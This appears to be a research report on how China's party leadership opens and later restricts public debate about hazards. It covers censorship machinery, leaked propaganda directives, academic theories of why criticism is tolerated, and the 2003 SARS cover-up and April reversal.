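# Public debates opened by China's leadership, from SARS and smog to AI loss of control

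## How a subject becomes open to debate in China

China's Communist Party controls what the country's news media and internet platforms may publish. Several times since 2003 it has nonetheless allowed open public debate about a dangerous problem, such as an epidemic, tainted food or polluted air, and later restricted what people could say about it. The restrictions can come quickly, as they did with a documentary about smog. On 28 February 2015 a website of the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, carried "Under the Dome", by the former television reporter Chai Jing. The environment minister compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that energised the American environmental movement, and within days it had hundreds of millions of views, as Wong (2015) reported in the *New York Times*. On 6 March the major Chinese video sites deleted it on orders from the party's Central Propaganda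 Department.

### Who decides

The Central Propaganda Department directs the news media, and the state agencies that license newspapers and broadcasters follow its instructions. Online, the main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Xi Jinping, China's leader, created it in 2014 to centralise internet censorship and propaganda, according to ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China’s Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*. The CAC is also the office of a party commission that Xi heads. Other agencies can also order censorship. A former employee of Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that even the Ministry of Agriculture could order the site to remove posts (*The business of censorship*, 2016).

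Party newspapers speak for the leadership, so other editors read their coverage for signs of what is safe to publish. Commercial outlets need readers, which gives them more reason to go beyond that coverage. *Breaking Beijing's Script* (Parete, 2025) recounts that after a deadly boat accident in May 2025, the official media kept to a common script, while one Shanghai news outlet wrote about negligence and safety warnings that had been ignored. But official backing gives a story only limited protection. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2018) analyzed leaked orders from 2017 and found at least five that required websites to delete material first published by The Paper, a state-funded outlet in Shanghai. Another barred websites from forwarding news about an exiled billionaire, even when it came from official media. A film on a *People's Daily* website therefore had the approval of some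 officials, but not necessarily all.

Most of what ordinary people write passes through private companies. Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship* that Chinese law makes a platform liable for illegal content even if the company didn't know it was illegal. The authorities send orders about particular cases but no complete list of forbidden words, so each company compiles its own. This suits the government because companies could use an official list to excuse leaving up any word missing from it, whereas a company that has to guess what is forbidden will often delete more than it must. Companies that guess wrong can face severe penalties. The authorities shut Fanfou, China's first microblogging platform, for 16 months after its users posted about the 2009 riots in Urumqi. But companies also lose users when they delete too much, and CPJ found a January 2013 instruction telling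 Weibo's censors to be no stricter than Tencent, then Weibo's main competitor.

### From a central office to a deleted post

A propaganda directive is an instruction from a propaganda or internet office telling media and platforms what to publish, play down or delete. ChinaFile's *Censoring the News Before It Happens* (2013) reported that hundreds of these messages went out each day to website editors around the country. Many limit coverage without banning it. A typical one might allow stories about a deputy mayor's embezzlement only if the site leaves out the comment box.

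China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2015) published two leaked texts dated 3 March 2015. In one, a notice that Shanghai's propaganda department passed to the city's newsrooms, the News Bureau of the Central Propaganda Department told them to drop the smog film and concentrate on the Two Sessions, the annual March meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body, when officials control the news more tightly than usual. Only propaganda managers and the heads of media organisations were to see the notice, and they were to keep it secret. In the other, Beijing's internet management office gave websites until 9 p.m. to remove the film from their home pages and apps, and said it would check in five minutes.

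The former Weibo employee who gave CPJ several hundred pages of internal logs from 2011 to 2014 described how orders reached the platform's censors. A government relations specialist at Sina, Weibo's parent company, received instructions from various agencies over the messaging apps QQ and WeChat and passed them to the managers of the censorship department, who turned them into written orders for each shift. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Liu, 2026) describes the censors' work through Liu Lipeng, who joined the department in 2011. Software blocked the most sensitive phrases and highlighted milder words such as "government" for a human to judge. Each censor reviewed about 3,000 posts an hour and earned roughly as much as a local carpenter.

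The managers could choose how severely to censor posts. In January 2013 journalists at *Southern Weekly*, a Guangdong newspaper, protested that a propaganda official had rewritten their New Year editorial. The Central Propaganda Department apparently forbade reporters and editors to discuss the matter publicly. In the Weibo log for the same day, managers told censors to remove attacks on the official and calls for a resignation, but added that "ordinary mentions and ordinary negative posts do not need to be censored." Four days later they mainly asked censors to block sharing. If a post attacked the party and its leaders or called for protests, censors were to hide it from everyone except the person who posted it, who would not know it had been hidden.

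The last step is inspection. ProPublica reported that the CAC's Hangzhou office gave each local platform 100 points at the start of a quarter and deducted points for lapses, and that two sites lost ten points each in early 2020 over epidemic news. That year the CAC also commissioned an automated system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms to test how quickly they reacted, according to Batke and Edelson.

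### How outsiders learn of the orders

Directives are secret, so most of what the public knows about them comes from leaks. Many of these are in the archive of China Digital Times, a website based in California. Its editors warn that officials sometimes give orders orally, so the published wording may be inexact, and that the date on a directive may be the date of the leak. China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, February 6, 2020*, adds that some orders come from local authorities or go to a single sector, so they may not apply across China.

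A larger difficulty is that many directives never leak. Freedom House counted 341 leaked directives for 2013 and 2014 together, 81 for 2015, 95 for 2016 and 43 for 2017. The site's founder, Xiao Qiang, attributed the fall to the growing danger of passing orders on and doubted that officials were issuing fewer. A later leak supports his view. Radio Free Asia's *乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节* (2026) describes 718 directives to one video platform, LeTV, between March 2017 and March 2020, or about 240 a year, compared with the 43 that had surfaced from the whole country for 2017. Leakers also choose which orders seem worth the risk, so the archive over-represents subjects that trouble journalists. For the years after about 2016, the absence of a leaked order on a subject is therefore weak evidence that no order exists.

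Researchers can also test a platform directly by posting or searching for sensitive words and recording what happens, as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab did on Weibo in 2014. The results have become harder to interpret because platforms increasingly hide what they have censored, lists of sensitive words differ between companies, and some words trigger a block only in combination. Batke and Edelson quote a moderator who said that "concentration camp" passes on its own but becomes sensitive beside "Xinjiang". Tests also cannot show whether a company censored something because of an official order or out of its own caution.

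Tracking deletions over time measures the effect of an order more closely. Weiboscope, a project at Hong Kong University, recorded jumps in deleted Weibo posts in 2017 that matched particular leaked directives. It misses posts that a filter blocked before publication or that users decided not to write. As filtering moves earlier, a low count of deletions could mean that censors tolerate a subject or that they block posts about it before they appear. The best-documented cases are therefore those where a leaked order, a wave of deletions and a visible change in news coverage all fall on the same days.

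### Supervision and guidance

Two party doctrines govern how much criticism the system is supposed to allow. One is "supervision by public opinion" (舆论监督), the party's term for critical reporting that it accepts as a check on officials. Bandurski (2007), in *Supervision by public opinion 舆论监督*, traces it to the party congress of 1987, which asked the news media to support public criticism of errors in government work. Officials use the term to mean exposing corruption and abuse, mostly at lower levels and under party control. Some journalists have used it as a safe way to talk about press freedom, but the official meaning prevails. In 2005 the editor-in-chief of Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote in the party's journal that such supervision "cannot cover all matters and record everything", as quoted in CECC's *Xinhua Editor's Discussion of "Public Opinion Supervision" Illustrates Government's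 Approach to Censorship* (2005).

"Public opinion guidance" (舆论导向), the party's duty to steer what media and the public say, grew out of a brief loosening of press controls in 1989. On 6 May, with students demonstrating in Beijing, the party's general secretary Zhao Ziyang told propaganda officials: "Make the news a bit more open. There's no big danger in that." Newspapers did so, and by 18 May the *People's Daily* was printing sympathetic interviews about the hunger strikers and a photograph of its own staff on the march. After the killings of 4 June, the new leadership concluded that Zhao's remark had let support for the students dominate public opinion and had spread the unrest. Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion* documents this from an internal party magazine. The doctrine holds that where public opinion differs from the party's, the media must bring it back into line. Hu Jintao,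 Xi's predecessor, kept the older bans and added a more active method, in which officials set the agenda early. The China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media, calls this "Control 2.0". In February 2016 Xi called correct guidance the "heart and soul" of propaganda work.

A Chinese official can use a respectable phrase to justify permitting criticism of a hazard, but colleagues who want to stop the criticism can invoke a stronger one. The memory of 1989 also gives leaders a reason to fear loosening controls, which helps explain why restrictions can follow so soon after a speech encouraging debate.

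### Three ways a subject opens

In this report, an "opening" is a signal from a leader, ministry or party outlet after which the media and the public may discuss a problem more freely. The source of the signal affects how much protection it gives those who speak.

Zhao's remark in 1989 and Xi's 2026 warnings about AI are both cases of a top leader opening a subject to debate. Every editor can then cite the leader's words, which lower officials cannot easily contradict. Those words also set the approved wording, so a newspaper is safer repeating the warning than asking who caused the danger.

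A ministry or party outlet has less power to keep a subject open. In 2015 the environment minister praised a film about smog and the *People's Daily* website carried it, but neither had authority over the propaganda department. Debate opened this way lasts only until someone more powerful objects, and the objection may have nothing to do with the hazard. The stated reason for objecting to the film was the timing of the Two Sessions.

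Sometimes journalists or ordinary users force a subject into the open and leaders then adopt it. On 23 July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. A passenger's call for help on Weibo was reposted more than 100,000 times in ten hours. The next day the propaganda department told the media: "Do not question. Do not elaborate. Do not associate." Later orders called for stories about blood donors and free taxi rides. Liu recounts that the volume of posts overwhelmed the censors and that *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a commercial newspaper, ran a furious article against the railway ministry. The leaders' approval came after the orders restricting coverage. About a week after the crash Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site and promised an inquiry, and the government eventually admitted serious design flaws.

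The leadership usually does not adopt a subject. On 1 February 2026 police in Chengdu detained the investigative journalists Liu Hu and Wu Yingjiao, days after the two had accused a county party secretary of corruption, as CECC's *China Monitor #3* reports. The detentions drew wide public attention, and censors removed at least 21 articles about them, according to a count that the China Media Project cites. The police later released both men on bail. Supervision by public opinion is meant to cover the subject of their reporting, misconduct by a low-ranking official.

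### Durability and limits

Durability here has two parts: the time from an opening to the first restricting order, and the time from that order to the general removal of independent material. The two can differ greatly. China Digital Times (2015) published an order against promoting the smog film that was dated the day the film was released. The first interval was therefore zero days, and the second, which ended with the deletion order of 6 March, was six. Dates on leaked orders are uncertain, so intervals this short may be off by a day or more. A closing is the point at which orders or deletions end independent coverage or argument. Official coverage of the problem often continues afterwards, so counting articles would not reveal the closing.

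How free a discussion is while it lasts is a separate matter, and each case is checked on five points.

- **The hazard itself:** whether people may say that the danger is real and describe its scale.
- **Local blame:** whether they may name a county, a city, a province or a company as responsible.
- **Central blame:** whether they may fault national ministries, the party leadership or its policies. Wenzhou shows that this line can run through the middle of the central government, since the railway ministry took the blame and the leadership kept its distance from it.
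- **Independent organisers:** whether people outside the party-state may lead the discussion, collect evidence or form groups around it.
- **Collective action:** whether anyone may call for a protest, a strike or a petition.

The *Southern Weekly* affair suggests which kinds of criticism censors tolerate most and least. They left ordinary complaints up, removed calls for a provincial official to resign, and hid posts against the party's leaders or in favour of protest. In November 2015 three people who had joined the demonstration outside the newspaper received prison sentences of between two and a half and six years. By then the propaganda official whom the journalists had blamed was a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department.

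### What changed between 2003 and 2026

A case from 2003 is a weaker guide to the present than one from 2022, because China's system for controlling information changed in between. During the SARS epidemic there was no Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), no Weibo and no WeChat. Determined editors could print a story before an order to withhold it reached them, and no one could recall the copies readers already had.

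Most of the legal changes date from around 2017. From June of that year, online news providers, including individuals with public accounts, needed a licence, and the CAC took over managing them. From October, users had to register under their real names to comment, and the managers of chat groups became responsible for what members wrote. These rules, which Freedom House describes, most affect independent organisers, who can no longer count on anonymity. Independent reporting had already declined. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University found 175 investigative journalists in China in 2017, 58% fewer than in 2011, the year of the Wenzhou crash.

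Filtering has become faster and harder to dodge. Batke and Edelson report that as late as 2015, posts that replaced a banned word with a homophone stayed online three times longer, but that by 2021 Baidu and Tencent were checking for such substitutes. WeChat was inspecting images by 2017. Companies have also begun to anticipate what to censor. In May 2020, moderators at one social media app kept daily "public sentiment diaries", in which they picked out news that might catch on and chose keywords to ban in advance, according to VICE's *Adolf Xitler banned nicknames for China’s president exposed in leaked censor list*. Liu Lipeng told VICE that censors at Weibo in 2011 had only taken orders. Companies still employ many human moderators, who make up more than a fifth of ByteDance's staff of over 100,000, according to figures published by ChinaFile.

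The range of unwelcome speech has widened too. In September 2025 the CAC began a campaign against content that spreads panic, stirs hostility or exaggerates negative feelings, and three well-known influencers lost access to their accounts or had them restricted, according to Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025). None was a dissident in the ordinary sense. The charge of "spreading panic" could fit almost any vivid warning about a public danger. Two months later the party's Politburo held a study session on governing the internet. Xi's speech to that session drew attention online in December 2026, and China Digital Times' *Netizen Voices* (2026) headed its report on the reaction "Meeting the Challenge of the Internet by Banning All Online Criticism".

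The later cases are therefore better guides, especially to how long a subject stays open, since one that stayed open for weeks in 2003 might now close in days. The censorship system still makes odd mistakes. In July 2026 Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the party's anniversary, one of several such incidents collected by Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). The system also handles unfamiliar criticism poorly. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that repression leaves the filters with little to learn from, because people censor themselves or write in code, so new forms of criticism still need a human reader. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and has reasons to want this to be true, but the argument is sound for the first days of a new subject, before anyone has listed the words to block.

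## What research says about why criticism is tolerated

In January 2013, Weibo's managers told their censors to leave ordinary complaints about a propaganda official alone, although the censors could have deleted them all. Scholars offer four main explanations for such restraint. Censors may care more about preventing crowds than about silencing criticism. The central government may use the press to catch corrupt officials in the provinces, and restrain it when bad news mounts up. Journalists and officials may have reached an arrangement in which criticism is treated as advice. Finally, the authorities may see little need for bans because they can bury a subject or make it tedious to find. These explanations overlap, but they imply different ways for an open debate to end.

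### Preventing crowds

The best-known study is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, by King, Pan and Roberts (2013). In the first half of 2011 the three political scientists, then at Harvard, copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. Their 85 topics included the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, food safety, pollution and a video game. They drew a random sample of 127,283 posts from about 3.7 million.

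Censors removed about 13% of posts overall, mostly within a day. A topic's expected sensitivity made little difference. The deletion rate was 24% for the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive, 17% for the middle group and 16% for the least sensitive.

The kind of event people were discussing mattered much more. The researchers found 87 bursts, periods when posts on a topic jumped far above their normal number, and identified the event behind each one. They then compared the deletion rate during the burst with the topic's usual rate. On average, the rate rose by 27 percentage points for events with "collective action potential", but fell by one point for government policies and four for other news. An event had this potential if it involved a protest or organised crowd offline, a person who had organised one before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests.

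Whether a post criticized or supported the state made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80% of both kinds of posts on Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou over demolished housing, and about 10% of both kinds on the one-child policy, corruption policy and food prices. They left up a tirade that accused all of Yulin's city officials of having mistresses. They deleted a post about the Fuzhou bombings, even though it praised the government's compensation for demolished homes.

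New rules on lead from China's environmental protection agency set off a burst of discussion, very little of which was censored. But posts about lead poisoning in Jiangsu province, where villagers had gathered at a battery factory to demand answers about sick children, were among the most heavily censored in the study. So were posts about crowds rushing to buy salt after a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident, even though the rumour had nothing to do with the Chinese state.

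Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions, which censors deleted heavily whether or not there was a burst of posts. Censors could therefore delete posts in a debate about a hazard, even without any crowd, once people began to discuss how officials had hidden it.

A study of published posts misses any posts that a filter blocks before publication. King, Pan and Roberts therefore submitted their own posts for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 different posts of 100 to 200 characters between April and July 2013. Chinese speakers wrote posts for and against the government about four collective action events, including a village protest over land taken for a golf course, and about news that involved no protest, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. The researchers assigned the posts to accounts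 at random so that differences between accounts could not explain the result.

Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government instead of praising it had no consistent effect, even in posts that named officials. Censorship also did not clearly increase for posts about two events just outside the definition of collective action: the annual democracy march in Hong Kong, and an online campaign in which people photographed themselves holding signs protesting against a headmaster suspected of taking six schoolgirls to a hotel.

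Two-thirds of the sites used automatic filters to hold back at least some posts for review. The filters held 40% of all the team's submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of what the team wrote was never published. But the filters were crude. They reacted to words such as "masses" and "corruption", and held up praise for an anti-corruption policy more often than attacks on it. The human censors, rather than the filters, singled out collective action.

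If this explanation is right, open debate about a hazard ends when people gather over it or seem likely to, and censors then delete posts that praise the government as well as posts that criticize it. Until then, even harsh criticism of the central government should stay up.

### Criticism deleted without a crowd

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that a significant share of the posts in the 2011 data coincided with official consultations, in which the government had asked the public to criticise its proposals. Censors' tolerance of criticism the government requested reveals little about how they treat other criticism. After reanalysing the aggregate figures and studying censorship directives, they endorsed only a more conservative version of the original claim. Their objection matters for openings because an opening is also a kind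 of invitation to criticise. Once the invitation lapses, censors may stop tolerating criticism even when there is no sign of a crowd gathering.

A survey experiment with about 60 media professionals in *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) suggested that censors tolerate criticism of the government's performance but block challenges to the party's leading role. The sample is small, and the survey recorded people's judgements, not actual deletions. Still, the result fits the *Southern Weekly* affair, in which Weibo hid attacks on the party and its leaders. Keyword studies of the COVID-19 pandemic likewise found that platforms blocked phrases about the official response that did not call for people to gather.

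The posting experiment did not test criticism of the top leader, so King and colleagues examined real posts about Xi Jinping. In December 2013 Xi queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and the online discussion spread to corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. The researchers collected 82,280 posts. Censors deleted 18% of the critical ones and 14% of the supportive ones, a gap well within the margin of error. The researchers took the similar rates as support for their theory.

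But censors still removed nearly a fifth of the critical posts, even though no protest was likely. The team also checked three bursts of posts that touched on Tibet, Xinjiang and Ai Weiwei but involved no collective action, and found deletion rates of 12%, 10% and 6%. The comparison is rough because these were different conversations, but it suggests that censors treated Xi as a sensitive subject whatever people wrote about him.

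The definition of collective action is also broad. It covers people who have organised protests in the past, so the release of a music album by Ai Weiwei counted as one of the experiment's four collective action events. By this standard, a critic who has organised protests before can be a collective action risk without asking anyone to gather. Officials may well see it this way, but such a broad definition makes the theory hard to refute with cases of well-known activists.

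Between 2011 and 2013, King and colleagues collected the posts they studied. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the rules of 2017 did not yet exist, and tolerance seems to have narrowed since. In 2025 the authorities punished influencers for spreading gloom, even though the influencers had not organised anything. China Media Project's *The Silenced Profession* (2026) describes a journalist surnamed Li who lost nearly a quarter of his articles to deletion. It also says that watchdog stories officials once grudgingly accepted now routinely count as crossing the line. One reporter's experience can't replace a new nationwide measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the authorities suppress only collective action.

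A randomised experiment and millions of observed posts provide strong evidence that a post's connection to a crowd greatly increases its risk of deletion. The claim that criticism adds no risk of its own is much weaker. It may have been roughly true for criticism of policy and performance in 2011 to 2013, but it is a poor guide to what a person can safely write about the leadership today.

### A cap on bad news

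Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argues that a government may tolerate exposés because they can be useful to it. The central government cannot easily see which local officials are corrupt, and reporters can find out for it. But aggrieved citizens also learn from the reports how many others are aggrieved, and if the number is high enough, they may think a revolt could succeed. The government therefore wants some exposure of local officials, but not so much that people can work out how widespread the discontent is.

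*Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009) uses an earlier version of the model to show how a limit on reporting can achieve this. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 towns, and the number with a serious grievance in any year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A revolt's chance of success equals the share of towns that join it. Each aggrieved town assumes that all the other aggrieved towns will join, and joins only if it puts the chance of success above 80%.

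With a free press, 85 aggrieved towns in a year lead to 85 exposés and then a revolt. Suppose instead that censors stop all such stories after the fiftieth. Readers see 50 reports and know only that the true number is between 50 and 100. An aggrieved town will estimate about 78, slightly above the midpoint, because its own misfortune suggests a bad year. That is below the 80 at which towns revolt, so the town stays quiet. If the censors had waited for 60 reports, the estimate would have been about 82, and the towns would have revolted.

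The cap only slightly weakens the press as a check on officials. In a mild year with 30 aggrieved towns, the press reports every case. In the year with 85, an official in an aggrieved town still has a 59% chance of exposure, which may be enough to discourage corruption. Under a fixed cap, the share of bad news that is published therefore falls as discontent rises.

The 2014 article adds that the government may allow the media less freedom when it faces more information it cannot control, for instance from the internet. In the example, if social media were certain to reveal 20 grievances, newspapers could safely add fewer of their own.

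Lorentzen's evidence comes mainly from changes in the amount of Chinese news coverage. The Central Propaganda Department often let reporters investigate an incident for a while, then told them to write less or repeat official statements. It did this after the exposure of slave labour at brick kilns in 2007 and the Sichuan earthquake in 2008. Producers of an investigative programme on state television reportedly had a quota for negative stories. This evidence is consistent with a cap on negative coverage, but Lorentzen did not measure social tension or show that the limits changed with it.

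An editor whom Lorentzen interviewed gave another reason for the short windows. The longer reporters stay on a story, the more they move from the facts to the underlying causes. Lorentzen concedes that the model does not fully capture this. If debates close because of the total amount of bad news, an unrelated scandal or an economic downturn may end one in which nobody has said anything new. If they close because reporters start looking for causes, a debate may end even in calm times.

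The model also assumes that reporters cover only local cases, from which readers cannot directly learn the state of the whole country. This fits a story about a corrupt county boss but not one about smog over northern China or a national epidemic, because anyone who reads about those knows that millions of others are affected. If the reasoning behind the cap applies to such subjects, the government would end discussion of them sooner or have them covered as local failures with local culprits. Exposés of those culprits should return as tension eased.

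### Criticism offered as advice

Lorentzen treats journalists as a source of bad news whose volume the government adjusts. *Media Politics in China* (Repnikova 2017) gives them a more active role. It draws on Repnikova's 120 interviews with critical journalists, media and crisis experts, and officials, mostly about the decade before Xi came to power. The book describes "guarded improvisation", in which journalists and central officials keep adjusting to one another without settled rules, though the officials always hold more power. The vagueness benefits both sides, because journalists can test how far they may go and officials can retreat without having broken a promise.

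In a review of the book, Gow (2018) describes its analysis of 33 reports on coal-mine disasters that each killed more than 30 people. Reporters worked between local officials, who wanted to hide their dealings with mine owners, and the central government, which wanted to look responsive. They avoided naming the officials involved, portrayed the central government as decisive, and phrased their criticism as suggestions, often by quoting scholars from state think tanks. Repnikova told MERICS, in *Maria Repnikova on China’s media*, that journalists also follow the party's agenda. During Xi's anti-corruption campaign, for example, they investigated officials already under investigation.

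Repnikova's account of the Sichuan earthquake, summarised in Frenkiel's *Critical Journalism in China* (2019), is a useful rival to Lorentzen's. Coverage was fairly open at first. Then reporters began asking why so many schools had collapsed and how many pupils had died, and Sichuan officials lobbied their superiors and officials in Guangzhou to stop the newspaper *Southern Weekly*. As a compromise, the authorities restricted most investigations but let the magazine *Caijing* continue, and the central government raised school safety standards nationwide.

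A cap on bad news can explain why the reporting shrank, but bargaining better explains why a single magazine was exempted. It also explains the new safety rules. Bargaining can also reverse a closure. Before a party congress, Beijing officials shut the *Economic Observer* over a daring article. The central authorities ordered the paper to reopen because they decided that the closure would hurt the party's image more than the article had.

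Repnikova's account implies that a debate narrows gradually. Reporters who identify a fixable fault and propose a remedy would be able to continue longest, especially if the central government has already taken up the problem. Those who suggest that the political system is at fault would be stopped first. Officials may then adopt some of the proposals, so part of the criticism can still shape policy after newspapers stop publishing it.

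It is uncertain how well this describes China under Xi. According to Gow, Repnikova saw Xi's tighter control as a shift in the state's favour rather than a fundamental transformation. Fang (2024), in *Quality Journalism in China Is Not Dead*, partly agrees, saying that the authorities still seem to tolerate some investigations of local problems and corporate misconduct. But Fang also cites a count of investigative stories in *Southern Metropolis Daily*, which published 169 in 2011 and six in 2019. Those six may well have used all the techniques Repnikova describes, but a partnership that produces so few stories is much smaller than the one described in the interviews.

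### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the two censorship studies with King, has also argued that deletion is only part of the system. In *Censored* (2018), Roberts distinguishes three ways to keep people from information. Fear is the threat of punishment for writing, sharing or reading something. Friction is anything that makes information slower or harder to reach, such as a blocked website, a missing search result or a post that nobody can forward. Flooding means publishing so much other material that the unwelcome information is hard to notice.

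Fear can backfire on the government, because it works only if people know about the threat, and the threat can make them angry and curious. Roberts therefore expects officials to aim it at a fairly small group of journalists, activists and popular commentators. Friction and flooding are enough for most other people, who are busy and not especially interested in politics. They can get around a block or search for a missing article, but few bother, and many will not realise that anything is missing.

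The method works badly when people suddenly want information or notice that they have lost something. Roberts and William Hobbs found that when China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, many users acquired software to get around the block. The software also gave them access to other blocked sites. A gradual restriction might have prompted much less effort to evade it.

The main evidence on flooding is a study by the team that did the deletion research. *Reverse Engineering Chinese Government Information Controls* (King, 2024) lists the study under a title that describes the purpose of fabricated government posts as "strategic distraction, not engaged argument". The researchers estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year. The people writing them mostly cheered for China or changed the subject, and seldom answered critics. A flood is therefore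 likely to consist of cheerful, off-topic posts, with few rebuttals.

The earlier cases include both flooding and friction. The call for stories about blood donors after the Wenzhou train crash was a form of flooding. Weibo's limits on sharing during the *Southern Weekly* protest and the order to take the smog film off home pages were forms of friction.

Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, found a similar tendency in 1,403 secret directives to the media. Over the years, the propaganda authorities banned fewer reports and issued more instructions on how to cover events. Some of the change may reflect which directives people chose to leak. It also came before Xi had fully tightened controls.

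Roberts's account implies that many debates have no definite end. The subject drops out of recommendations and search results, official material replaces independent work, and a few prominent people receive warnings or lose their accounts. Others may still be able to write about the problem, but fewer and fewer people see their work. This makes it hard to measure how long a debate lasted. Where dated censorship orders are unavailable, a fall in the reach of independent posts may be the best available sign that a debate is closing, although the public could also simply have lost interest.

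### Predictions for an opened debate

The closing of a single debate can fit several of these accounts. When censors removed the smog film in 2015, no crowd had formed, but its hundreds of millions of viewers might have looked like the start of one. The Two Sessions had also made officials more cautious about bad news, and the restrictions had begun with the home pages. For each account, the table therefore includes an observation that the account could not easily explain.

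| Account | What should trigger a closing | What should remain sayable | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing crowds: King and colleagues | A protest, a rush on shops or a known organiser becomes linked to the hazard | Harsh criticism of policies and officials, including central ones, where no crowd is likely | Censors delete criticism of the centre but spare praise on the same subject, with no gathering in prospect |
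| A cap on bad news: Lorentzen | Reported discontent nears a dangerous level, even if much of it concerns other subjects | Individual cases with local culprits, and more of them in calm periods | Censors stop local exposés when tension is low, or allow a growing share of them as tension rises |
| Criticism offered as advice: Repnikova | Reporters move from fixable faults to the political system, or local officials win support for a ban | Remedies, expert advice and problems that the centre has already taken up | Reports that propose remedies disappear as fast as direct accusations against the leadership |
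| Fear, friction and flooding: Roberts | No single event is necessary; reach shrinks while official material grows, and a few prominent voices face punishment | Much of the criticism, for small audiences and people willing to search | Independent work stays prominent and easy to share until a sudden, conspicuous ban |

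## SARS in 2003: concealment, a sudden opening and its end

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a form of pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was new to medicine when the first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. By July 2003 SARS had killed 774 people in 11 countries, 349 of them in mainland China, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2003* (2004). Chinese officials hid or played down the epidemic for most of its first five months. In April 2003 the leadership abruptly admitted how serious it was, and the press had about two months of unusual freedom to cover it.

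### Silence in Guangdong

In early January people in the Guangdong city of Heyuan rushed to buy antibiotics because they had heard of a mystery epidemic. Local newspapers covered the rush mostly to deny that there was an epidemic. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003) quotes one headline, "The Appearance of an Unknown Virus in He Yuan is a Rumor".

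On 27 January medical investigators sent Guangdong's health bureau a top-secret report on the disease. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), nobody authorized to open it was available for three days. Under the state secrets rules, any outbreak of infectious disease was secret until the Ministry of Health announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed an outbreak before then risked prosecution, and Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the report with other provinces or warn Hong Kong.

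The news travelled by mobile phone instead. People forwarded the text message "There is a fatal flu in Guangzhou" 40 million times on 8 February and 45 million times two days later, according to *Southern Weekly* figures that Zeitlin cites in *SARS and the Chinese Media*. On 11 February provincial officials acknowledged 305 cases at a press conference. Hu Jintao, then the new party leader, reportedly told Guangdong to let its media cover the disease, and the weekly *21st Century World Herald* published eight pages on it. But some journalists began to question how the province had handled the outbreak, and on 23 February Guangdong's propaganda bureau stopped the coverage, ending a first opening that had lasted 12 days, mostly in one province.

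The Two Sessions in March, which installed Hu as president and Wen Jiabao as premier, prolonged the silence. Propaganda officials banned all negative news, including about SARS, and forbade the media to report the World Health Organization's first global warning on 15 March. *Southern Metropolis Daily* still contradicted the official claim that Guangdong had the virus under control. According to Zeitlin, the provincial party secretary threatened to close the paper and made it withdraw its reporter from Beijing.

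### Jiang Yanyong and the April reversal

On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that Beijing had seen 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at the army's No. 301 Hospital, knew from colleagues that this was false. The next day he sent a statement to the main state broadcaster and a Hong Kong television station, but neither replied. Susan Jakes, a Beijing correspondent for *Time*, received a copy on 8 April. She checked it against another source and met Jiang in a hotel tea house, where he refused to be anonymous. Jakes tells the story in Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong* (2023).

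That night *Time* published *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). Jiang said that a single military hospital had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. He also said that in March health officials had told hospital leaders to keep quiet to "ensure stability" during the Two Sessions. When World Health Organization inspectors visited Beijing the following week, one hospital moved its SARS patients to a hotel, and another drove its patients around the city in ambulances until the inspectors had left.

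Jiang may have hastened a reversal that had already begun. Fewsmith, in *China's Response to SARS*, cites a *Washington Post* report that Wen had complained on 7 April that the army was not sharing its figures. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, warned officials not to delay or conceal reports. The dismissals seem to have been a last-minute decision. On 18 April Xinhua still named Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, as deputy heads of a new SARS task force, and on the morning of 20 April foreign reporters expected both men at a press conference.

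Neither Zhang nor Meng came. Gao Qiang, a deputy health minister, announced that Beijing had 339 confirmed cases, 402 suspected cases and 18 deaths, up from the earlier official figures of 37 cases and four deaths. Gao denied a cover-up and blamed hospitals under different authorities for not sharing their numbers. Less than an hour later, Xinhua reported that the party had removed Zhang and Meng from their party posts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*. PBS (2003) reported that the city's total had passed a thousand by 28 April.

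| Date in 2003 | Official SARS cases in Beijing | Official deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 | 3 |
| 8 April | 19 | 4 |
| 9 April | 22 | 4 |
| Days before 20 April | 37 | 4 |
| 20 April | 339 | 18 |
| 28 April | 1,199 | 59 |

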